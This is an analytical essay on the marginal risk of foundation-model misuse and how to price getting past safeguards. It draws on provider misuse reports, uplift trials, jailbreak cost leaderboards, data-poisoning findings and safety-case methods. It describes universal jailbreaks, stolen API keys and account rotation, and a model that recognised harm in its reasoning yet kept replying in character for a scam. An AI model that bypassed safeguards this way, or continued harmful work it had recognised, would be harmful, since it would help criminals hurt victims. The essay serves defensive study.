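People could do much of this harm before foundation models existed, so the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond older tools or other models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing this risk in models with openly available weights. The assessor first names the threat and the attacker's resources, then describes how much of that harm already occurs and what limits it. The assessor then asks what the model adds, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

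Existing defences can cancel much of the help a model gives an attacker. A phishing email, for instance, goes through the same spam filters whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to seven published analyses of open-model misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong.

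The idea can also be written as a subtraction. If people make *n* attempts, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a success does harm *h*, the marginal risk is

*n*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀*h*₀,

where 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. Uplift experiments mostly measure *p*, by giving volunteers a task and seeing how well they do. They can't show whether a model would tempt more people to try, or let one attacker reach more victims. For fraud and cybercrime, those two effects may well be larger.

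### One catastrophe or many small crimes

Suppose twenty people in a decade make a serious attempt at a mass-casualty weapon, and each has a one in ten chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A safeguard that halves each person's chance only reduces this to 64 per cent. To reduce it to 18 per cent, the safeguard would have to cut each person's chance to one in a hundred. By contrast, a safeguard that halves the success rate of fraud is well worth having because it halves the losses.

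The number of requests an attack needs also matters, because each request gives the provider another chance to notice it. If monitoring has a one in a thousand chance of detecting misuse in each request, an attacker who needs 50 requests has a 95 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 5,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance.

Real fraud can be far larger than that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, an app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Volume like this helps a provider only if it can tell that the accounts belong together. Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable, so they show what attackers have done with a hosted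 model but not how common such misuse is. The evidence also comes mostly from Anthropic itself, although outside reporting supports parts of it.

The poisoner and the dating-app studio therefore call for different measures. A provider has to block the poisoner's requests before he gets an answer, since catching him afterwards may be too late. A strict filter is practical if few other people need help with the subject. Because he has few resources, losing the model may end his project. A strict filter on flirtatious messages or sales emails would annoy millions of customers, so a provider does better to fight fraud by watching for patterns over days or weeks and closing accounts. The studio will treat each closed account as a business expense, and the provider's aim is to make those expenses exceed the studio's takings.

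### Biological and chemical weapons

A biological attack requires knowledge, practical skill, materials and a laboratory. Anthropic has suggested that a sufficiently advanced model could help with the knowledge and skill by guiding people to reliable information, explaining hard-to-find know-how, and analysing data on the spot. Evidence for this was weak at first. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for an attack.

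*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of practical skill so far. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they had to produce was a harmless one common in gene therapy. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

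The core sequence consisted of three tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. Models may have helped with growing cells, which 68.8 per cent of people with models managed, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

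These results do not rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and with so few completions the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The volunteers also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

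Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with models beat the experts, who had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

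The safeguards on those models seem to have hindered the novices little. According to the paper's abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. In the main text, the claim is only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. Participants who didn't mention refusals may never have met one, perhaps because their questions looked like ordinary biology. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how the safeguards would handle a request for a weapon.

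The tasks are a more likely explanation for the difference between the two studies than safeguards, since classifiers were switched off in the trial that found the smaller effect. Answering a virology question takes knowledge, which models have plenty of, but keeping cells alive also takes manual skill and the ability to spot contamination. A novice must also recognise when a model is wrong, and in the laboratory the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. The laboratory trial's main measure required success at three hard tasks, so models could help at nearly every step without changing the number of people who completed all three.

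One of the computer-based tests, a virus-design exercise, supports this explanation. All the novices received the key scientific paper, and those with models scored no better than those without (0.534 against 0.582). Refusals and a faulty set of instructions also affected the exercise, but it suggests that a model adds little once people have the information they lacked.

The practical barrier may not last. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post comparing the studies, describes a case that neither tested, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The laboratory that takes the order would then be a better place to stop the attack than the model. Both experiments used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones. Anthropic says its 2025 models were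 clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

The five biological cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved working scientists rather than novices, and the company does not claim that any of them meant harm. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Civilian researchers would apparently have done the work at a military institute. Another researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, but classifiers limited the work to two of the weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. A third user got a complete grant application for poxvirus research from a much stronger model in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus.

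Scientists like these already have skill and laboratories, so a model mainly saves them time. Access control looks more promising against novices who depend on a hosted model and have no other expert to ask. Monitoring is harder to rely on, because an attacker may need only a few exchanges and a weapons project can look like vaccine research. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through trusted-user programmes that check people's identities and institutions.

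Neither experiment tested chemistry, though the barriers there are probably similar. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and its own chemical plant, yet the sarin it used was impure.

### Cyberattack

Computer criminals have traditionally been short of skilled people and of working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the search for such flaws. They knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open model, and defenders could use the same tools. One of their stated assumptions was that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

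That assumption now looks doubtful. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, in which attackers linked to China used Claude to automate large parts of their hacking. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the targets included government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and that the attackers breached a small number of them. AI was helping less capable people too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware.

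By September 2026, Anthropic had found the espionage campaign's methods among every class of attacker it investigated. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, many of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. A group in China that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and, in one month, found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

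According to Anthropic, none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. The change was that one person could get more work done. In the inequality from the first section, *c* fell while *V* stayed about the same, so more targets became worth attacking. These cases concern a hosted model, so they don't directly overturn the 2024 conclusion about open models. But they do show attackers automating work that Kapoor and colleagues had not yet seen malicious users automate with open models.

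Restricting access to the most capable models seems to help. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Anthropic also found no cyberattacks that used its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, although it can only count the attacks it detects. Access control is weaker for models on general sale, because attackers steal the API keys that let a paying customer's software use the model. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, so the traffic looked like it came from the keys' owners. A campaign that long gives the people monitoring it plenty of activity to examine, but they have very little time when a break-in takes three hours.

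### Scams and propaganda

Scammers are limited by the hours of labor available to them. The dating-app studio paid real people for work Claude could not do, such as live video calls, and showed its customers about three artificial profiles for every human one. Its instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companionship app, and the conversations themselves revealed neither the deception nor the charges. In a few conversations, though, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character.

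Refusals are therefore a weak defence against this kind of fraud. A provider can learn more from the accounts, because an operation of this size constantly needs new ones. Identity and payment checks make each new account more expensive, and closing accounts quickly reduces what the scammer gets from each one. Both measures raise the cost per victim, which matters when the scammer earns little from each victim.

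Propagandists, on the other hand, are usually short of an audience, which a model can't supply. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about seventy fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some twenty languages, and more than 250 fake accounts promoted them. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. Of the nine influence operations in the 2026 report, those backed by state media reached the most people. One Russian operator in the Central African Republic, for example, supplied a local radio station with material every day.

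A state broadcaster can pay writers, so more expensive access to a model would barely affect it. Higher costs might deter smaller operators, such as one in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news in batches. Monitoring has an advantage here that it lacks against other kinds of misuse, because the provider may see a campaign in preparation, before social media companies have any posts to examine. Anthropic stopped several of these campaigns at that stage, so their small audiences are weak evidence of what they could have achieved.

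### Surveillance

Governments that want to watch large numbers of people need engineers, analysts and translators. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Claude to streamline this work, including the choice of targets. In Mali, a single consultant built the state intelligence service a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks. A Chinese intelligence unit concerned with religious affairs used to employ many teams of analysts, but Anthropic says the unit is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Another operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write messages in the local dialect to try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

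The risk of punishment hardly affects these operators' decisions, because the people who would normally punish them are their customers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Iran, but the operators got access anyway. Getting around such blocks takes some money and effort, which a security service can easily spare.

How much a ban achieves depends on whether the user still needs the model. When Anthropic closed the Malian consultant's account, it stopped further engineering on Claude, but the finished platform kept working because it ran on local computers with a local model. A ban is more disruptive to an office that uses a hosted model to write its daily reports, because the reports stop until the office finds another account or model. Providers therefore have to catch toolmakers while they are still writing their software, which may look ordinary at that stage.

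### Abusive imagery

People who make sexual images of others without their consent already have most of what they need. Photo-editing software could produce such images long before foundation models, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless found considerable marginal risk from open image models. Someone with technical skill can adapt one to depict a specific person, and people with no skill can then use it.

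The developer of a hosted image model can block these requests. But many open models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, with no provider to check identities or review requests. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that stopping such models from spreading is generally not feasible. They consider it more practical to act against people who distribute versions made for this purpose, and to have online platforms remove the images. Their assessment dates from 2024, but nobody has been able to recall the models that were already public then. Generated sexual images of children raise the same difficulty, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that these images may overwhelm the police.

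The table compares the six threats. The last two columns concern hosted models only.

| Threat | What the attacker is short of | What the model supplies | Does access control make it scarcer? | Does monitoring make it scarcer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Practical skill, materials, a laboratory | Knowledge, planning, troubleshooting | Yes for novices; mostly a delay for trained scientists | Only partly, because the work may need few requests and resemble ordinary research |
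| Cyberattack | Skilled labour, working exploits | Both, around the clock | Yes for the most capable models; stolen keys weaken it for the rest | Yes in long campaigns; less in break-ins that take hours |
| Fraud and scams | Working hours | Endless conversation | Somewhat, by making each account dearer | Yes, if the provider can link the accounts |
| Influence operations | An audience | Text, fake personas, software | Little for states; more for small operators | Yes, if the provider acts before publication |
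| Surveillance | Engineers, analysts, translators | Software, analysis, translation | Little, because governments can afford ways around it | Yes for continuing analysis; no for finished software |
| Abusive imagery | Almost nothing | Realistic images of a chosen person | Little while open models are available | Little, for the same reason |

### Harms that higher costs barely touch

A state with its own model decides what the model may do, and no outside company can cut off its access. Companies can also use a rival's hosted model to improve their own. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, and that Alibaba used such material to train its Qwen models. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. Access controls can slow the copying, but they do not restrict people who use the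 resulting model.

These controls do little to restrain the developers who run them. A company that wanted to use its own model for fraud or political manipulation would not have to get past its own identity checks, and a government might compel a company to exempt its agencies. Restraining a developer or a government takes courts, auditors or elections. Even a well-intentioned company decides which uses count as harmful. In an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objects that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

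Innocent-looking requests, like the phishing email in the previous section, can also get past safeguards that judge them one at a time. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but refused less consistently when the individual tasks looked harmless. It would not write explicit profiles or propaganda for two other Iranian units, but it wrote much of their surveillance software. In two of the biological cases, researchers worked on toxins largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons.

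Measures that rely on deterrence do nothing to prevent accidents. A careless virologist with a university post would pass an identity check and wouldn't fear prosecution for an accident he doesn't expect. Anthropic notes that the bird flu research could have led to a harmful laboratory accident as well as to deliberate harm. A classifier that blocks such work regardless of motive might prevent some accidents, but the researcher could still do the experiment without a model, and the experiment's safety would then depend on the laboratory.

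## How can the cost of misuse be measured?

Computer security had a version of this problem long before foundation models. Buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so companies advertised features they could count, such as strong encryption, and their rivals copied them. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring security as a price instead, and defined the "cost to break" a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. This figure depends only on the most efficient attacker, however long others would take.

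Schechter proposes finding that price by offering rewards. If a stranger sells a company a working attack on a rival's product for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same money, so the rival's cost to break is at most $5,000. To show that its own product is stronger, the company offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have a reason to report it, so the product's cost to break is now at least the reward. AI companies run similar schemes, including a bounty that Anthropic offered for breaking its classifiers. The lower bound is harder to establish for a model because blocking one jailbreak may leave many close variants working, and the reports may never stop.

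### One break-in, many victims

Schechter suggested that a system that costs $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, assuming the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, model a thief who finds an unreported flaw in a widely used program and robs one victim after another until somebody discovers how he gets in. Suppose each theft brings an expected profit *g*, after allowing for failures and punishment, and each use of the flaw has a probability *d* of exposing it. The flaw is then worth *g*/*d* to him. If the profit is $7,000 per theft and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the flaw is worth $70,000. Doubling the chance of exposure halves that value to $35,000, even if the flaw is no harder to find and the thief is no more likely to go to prison.

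A universal jailbreak, once found, works for many requests until the provider notices and blocks it. If each use has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the jailbreak, it lasts for 50 uses on average, and at 10 per cent it lasts for ten. The hours spent finding it are the same in both cases, so they are an incomplete measure of how well a model is protected.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley offered an explanation for why most internet users escape harm although they neglect basic precautions. A scalable attack, such as a mass email, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it is profitable only against the few people who have much more to steal than average. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans, for example, have above-average wealth. Most users therefore never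 face most attacks, however clever those attacks are.

In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley adds that an attacker's costs include finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and that the gain must also cover the cost of failed attempts. His example is stolen bank passwords, which are cheap because banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves run short of people willing to receive and forward the money long before they run short of passwords.

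Herley classed labour-intensive manipulation of individuals as an attack that does not scale. The dating-app studio described in the previous section suggests that foundation models are making some of these frauds more scalable, because a model can hold a personal conversation with each of thousands of victims for little more than the price of the computing.

### When an attacker goes ahead

A simple rule combines these ideas. An attacker who weighs gains against costs goes ahead if

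*pV* > *F*/*k* + *nc* + *qL*.

As in the first section, *p* and *V* are the chance and value of success, and *q* and *L* are the chance of being caught and the resulting loss. Two costs now replace the single cost used there. *F* is the one-time cost of getting past the safeguards, which *k* people share, and *c* is the cost of each of the attacker's *n* uses of the model.

Sharing a jailbreak does so much damage because it spreads *F* over more people. If someone posts one on a forum, *k* goes up and each person's share of *F* shrinks towards zero, but everyone still pays *nc* in full. An extra tenth of a cent per message would have cost the dating-app studio about $2,360 for its 2.36 million messages, however little it had spent getting past the safeguards. The same increase would cost someone who needs only 50 answers five cents.

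The terms also affect one another. A provider is more likely to notice a jailbreak that a hundred people use than one that a single person keeps secret, so a larger *k* tends to lower *p* for everyone using it. Criminals who understand this have a reason to sell a good jailbreak to a few customers rather than publish it.

Some attackers do not weigh gains against costs in this way. Schechter and Smith limited their model to thieves, who will not mount an attack they expect to lose money on, and contrasted them with terrorists. For someone bent on mass murder, *V* may be so large that no realistic expense would deter him. Herley notes that an infinite gain would remove the profit constraint, and the defender would again have to block every attack.

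But even an attacker whom no price deters can run out of resources. He succeeds only if *F*/*k* + *nc* is within his budget and he, or somebody he can recruit, has the necessary skill. The risk of prison matters only if he could be arrested before he finishes. Lack of skill is a different obstacle from a high price, because an unskilled attacker could spend a year looking for a jailbreak and not find one. That obstacle disappears as soon as he can buy a working jailbreak or copy one from a website. For this attacker, whether anyone shares the jailbreak may therefore matter more than how long it took to find.

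### Hours of expert work

Most published measurements estimate *F*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, the time rose about 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025) about the institute's work, gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one.

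The two times are hard to compare directly. Davies says that his team broke the earlier model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes leave out the work of inventing it. The seven hours presumably include some search for a new attack. If so, part of the 40-fold rise is the difference between reusing a jailbreak and having to find one. The defender still gains, since the later model evidently resisted what was publicly available, but the ratio does not show that finding a jailbreak takes 40 times as long as it did before. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones.

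The two models also don't represent the whole market. Testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Some companies' latest models took about half an hour to jailbreak, and others took about five hours. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, a result the British government repeated in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

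Davies attributes the improvement to spending on safeguards rather than to smarter models. In a competition run by the institute and the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific reasoning accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes a similar judgement from the institute's full report, that differences in robustness usually depend on how much effort and resource a company has put into its defences. Developers therefore can't expect models to resist jailbreaks better just because they become more capable.

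An assumed wage converts hours of work into money. At $100 an hour, a universal jailbreak cost about $17 for the earlier model and about $700 for the later one. If 100 people share the second jailbreak, it costs $7 per person, less than a lone attacker would have paid for the first.

Whether $700 deters an attacker depends on who is paying. The sum is trivial for an intelligence service or for a fraud ring that expects to make tens of thousands of dollars with the model, but it would put off a bored teenager. Attackers with modest prospects fall in between. Suppose an extortionist has a 5 per cent chance of making $20,000, so *pV* is $1,000. He needs 50 uses of the model at $2 each and faces a 1 per cent chance of a punishment he considers as bad as losing $50,000. If he pays the whole $700 for a jailbreak, his costs are $700 + $100 + $500 = $1,300, so he doesn't attempt the extortion. If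 he splits the $700 equally with 99 others, his costs fall to $607, and he goes ahead.

This calculation does not fit the novice poisoner well, because he lacks the expertise to do the work in seven hours and can hardly advertise for someone who has it. His own search might take months or never succeed, so raising the cost to $700 could protect the public from him even though he could afford that. The protection lasts only until someone who has done the work makes it available to him.

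The institute warns that its measure does not capture whether the information a model gives is accurate or whether a novice could follow it, so a model's compliance may not indicate risk.

### A price for each model

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published dollar figures for several companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 360 harmful requests, split evenly among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on over 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain. An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content.

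The team tried 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on each model. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random from mostly public material, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. To keep testing affordable, the team first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain, then tested only the promising ones on larger sets. The costs in the table come from the random search alone.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Cost of finding one in any domain | Cost in biology | Cost in each other domain |
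|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 | over $14,200 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 | over $14,200 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including the two that were cheap to break in other domains. The headline figure of $58 for Grok 4.5 is therefore not the price of getting help with a pathogen. Expert guidance did not produce a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 either, although it had produced ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The institute likewise found that the same model can be well defended in biology and poorly defended in other subjects,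 so a single price for a model can be misleading.

Skill made a large difference. About 6 per cent of the random candidates were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 per cent and 46 per cent. An attacker with the expert's experience would probably spend much less on computing than the table shows, though the value of the attacker's time would add to the cost.

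The figure of $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, because the researchers could not calculate an average cost from zero successes. If a fraction *x* of all candidates were universal, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *x* is about 0.003. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. So with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about three candidates in a thousand are universal, and an attacker would have to try at least 330 or so on average to find one. The researchers put the cost of a search that long at $14,200 per domain.

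The bound depends on how long the researchers searched. If they had tried 10,000 candidates without success, the bound for the same model would have been about ten times higher. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore may not be equally hard to break, even though their figures are identical, and the true cost for either could be far above $14,200. The bound also applies only to this kind of search. The test left out a class of attacks that the report describes as more powerful but more expensive, and one of these might succeed where all 1,500 candidates failed.

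The finite sums are fees for querying the model, not market prices. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the labour of building them. They also assume that he tests a promising candidate on about a hundred requests to confirm that it works reliably, whereas a real attacker might stop as soon as he had the answers he wanted. Without the cheap first screening, the typical cost per domain would rise from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

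These choices change the dollar figures several-fold, but Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest under every setting the researchers tried. They therefore describe the figures as a relative comparison for attackers who lack the researchers' tools, not as an absolute price. The graders also missed about 24 per cent of the successes that human reviewers identified, so the counts are probably somewhat low. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Grok 4.5 was much easier to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but not that criminals were paying $58 to do so.

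### Is circumvention getting cheaper or dearer?

In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reported some evidence that getting past safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to what developers spend to build and maintain them. This seemed to contradict the 40-fold rise that the British government publicised a month later.

The two findings are compatible because one is about the attacker's cost and the other is about that cost relative to the developer's. Suppose that a developer's spending on safeguards rises from $100,000 to $10 million while the cost of a jailbreak rises from $17 to $700. The attacker's cost has risen about 41-fold and the developer's 100-fold, so circumvention has become cheaper relative to defence. The developer's spending figures here are invented. The institute timed only the attackers, so testing the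 claim about relative cost would also require reliable figures for what developers spend.

The update's evidence also concerns a different kind of attack. In its example, data poisoning, someone plants documents in a model's training data so that particular phrases later trigger unwanted behaviour. As few as 250 documents can be enough, whatever the size of the model. An attacker can produce that many with little effort, and a developer who collects text from much of the internet will find it hard to rule them out. But this is little help in estimating how long an expert needs to get biological information out of a finished model.

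The update reports some progress against attacks on finished models. Developers' own figures show a slight fall in the success rate of prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to get round safeguards. Attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed roughly 7 per cent of the time, which is easily enough for an attacker with an automated script.

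The attacker's own cost matters more to who will attempt misuse than the ratio between that cost and the developer's spending. The decision rule does not include the developer's spending, and a poisoner facing a $700 obstacle does not care whether it cost a thousand dollars or a million to build. The ratio matters to the developer, who has to decide whether to keep paying. But a company with hundreds of millions of customers can spread its spending over all of them, so an unfavourable ratio need not make the defence a bad investment.

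Neither measure stays valid for long. Davies reports that whenever defenders made progress, his team devised more sophisticated attacks, and he expects this to continue. A figure of seven hours applies to one model, tested with one team's methods at one time. Someone repeating the test a year later might need less time because better methods had become public, or more because the developer had fixed the weaknesses.

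### Are answers obtained past safeguards worse?

So far the calculation has treated a jailbroken model as if it were as capable as the original. But in earlier research, complicated jailbreaks seemed to distract a model from its task and cause more mistakes, a loss that researchers named the "jailbreak tax". In the decision rule, a heavy tax would lower *p*, since a poisoner who follows wrong instructions is likely to fail. It might also raise *n*, because he would have to ask again and compare the answers.

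In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much performance five Claude models lost when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning and compared the scores with the same models' normal scores. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 per cent of its score on average (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent (7.1 percentage points) when it could reason at maximum length.

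The researchers put each question in ten different ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak and test, which favors the attacker. A real attacker without an answer key could not easily tell which wording worked best, so he might lose more performance. The percentages also understate the loss because a model that had lost all its knowledge would still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

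The penalty also varied with the task. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0 per cent on the test that depended most on recalling facts and 21.8 per cent on the one that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task with tools, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent. The researchers treat the link with reasoning as suggestive, because they had only five tests, which also differed in other ways. If the link holds, someone who wants a fact from a strong model would lose almost no performance, while someone who wants it to plan and carry out a long project might still lose a good deal.

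An average over 28 jailbreaks may be the wrong figure for a determined attacker, who would choose the best one. The strongest automated attack in the study lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2 per cent. It also got 92 to 100 per cent of a small set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. Attacks that evaded the classifiers more successfully did not produce worse answers, so the defender could not count on a trade-off between evasion and answer quality.

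Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. The evidence comes from one company's models, but it supports that advice, because a protection that shrinks as models improve does least to limit the most dangerous ones. FAR.AI cites the study and says that the tax disappears as capabilities increase, though it did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate. Its claim is nearly right for multiple-choice questions, but the preliminary finding of a 40 per cent loss on the longer task suggests that it is too early to say the same of all tasks.

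### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might go from knowing that a jailbreak takes seven hours to deciding whether to release the model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical company whose hosted model could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

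Experts first write a set of requests that someone attempting misuse would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled after each hour of work. The result is a curve rather than a single completion time. The curve stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply if a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak, but it rises steadily if they have to defeat the safeguards afresh for every request.

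Closing the testers' accounts would interrupt their work, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their total. A separate team measures how long getting round the identity checks and opening a new account takes. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

The developer then estimates the annual risk as

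*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a success. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance that someone who spends time *t* on an attempt will succeed, and *f*(*t*) describes how many people are prepared to spend that long. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the model's uplift, expressed as expected damage.

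Safeguards change *p*(*t*). If a novice could make *r* requests to the unprotected model in 60 days, and getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 90, then he needs 150 days to reach the chance of success he would have had after 60, assuming nothing else about the attempt changes.

As a simplified example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, and anyone who reaches the end of the project has a 10 per cent chance of success. With the unprotected model, the project takes 60 days and 40 per cent of those who start would persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 a year. With safeguards, it takes 150 days. If only 5 per cent would persist, the expected number falls to 0.05. Without any model, the project takes 200 days and 2 per cent would persist, which gives 0.02. Compared with having no model, the unprotected model therefore adds 0.38 expected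 successes a year and the protected model adds 0.03.

This method covers both attackers who stop because the effort is not worth it and those who run out of time, since *f*(*t*) records only when people give up, whatever their reason. However, it does not account for a novice who abandons the model and goes back to books. If safeguards added 200 days in the example, the formula would give a lower risk with the model than without it, which is best read as zero uplift.

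The calculation continues after release, when far more people can look for jailbreaks and share them. In the hypothetical case, the red team keeps working, searches the internet for new methods and may buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. The developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices still needed a long time to finish their projects.

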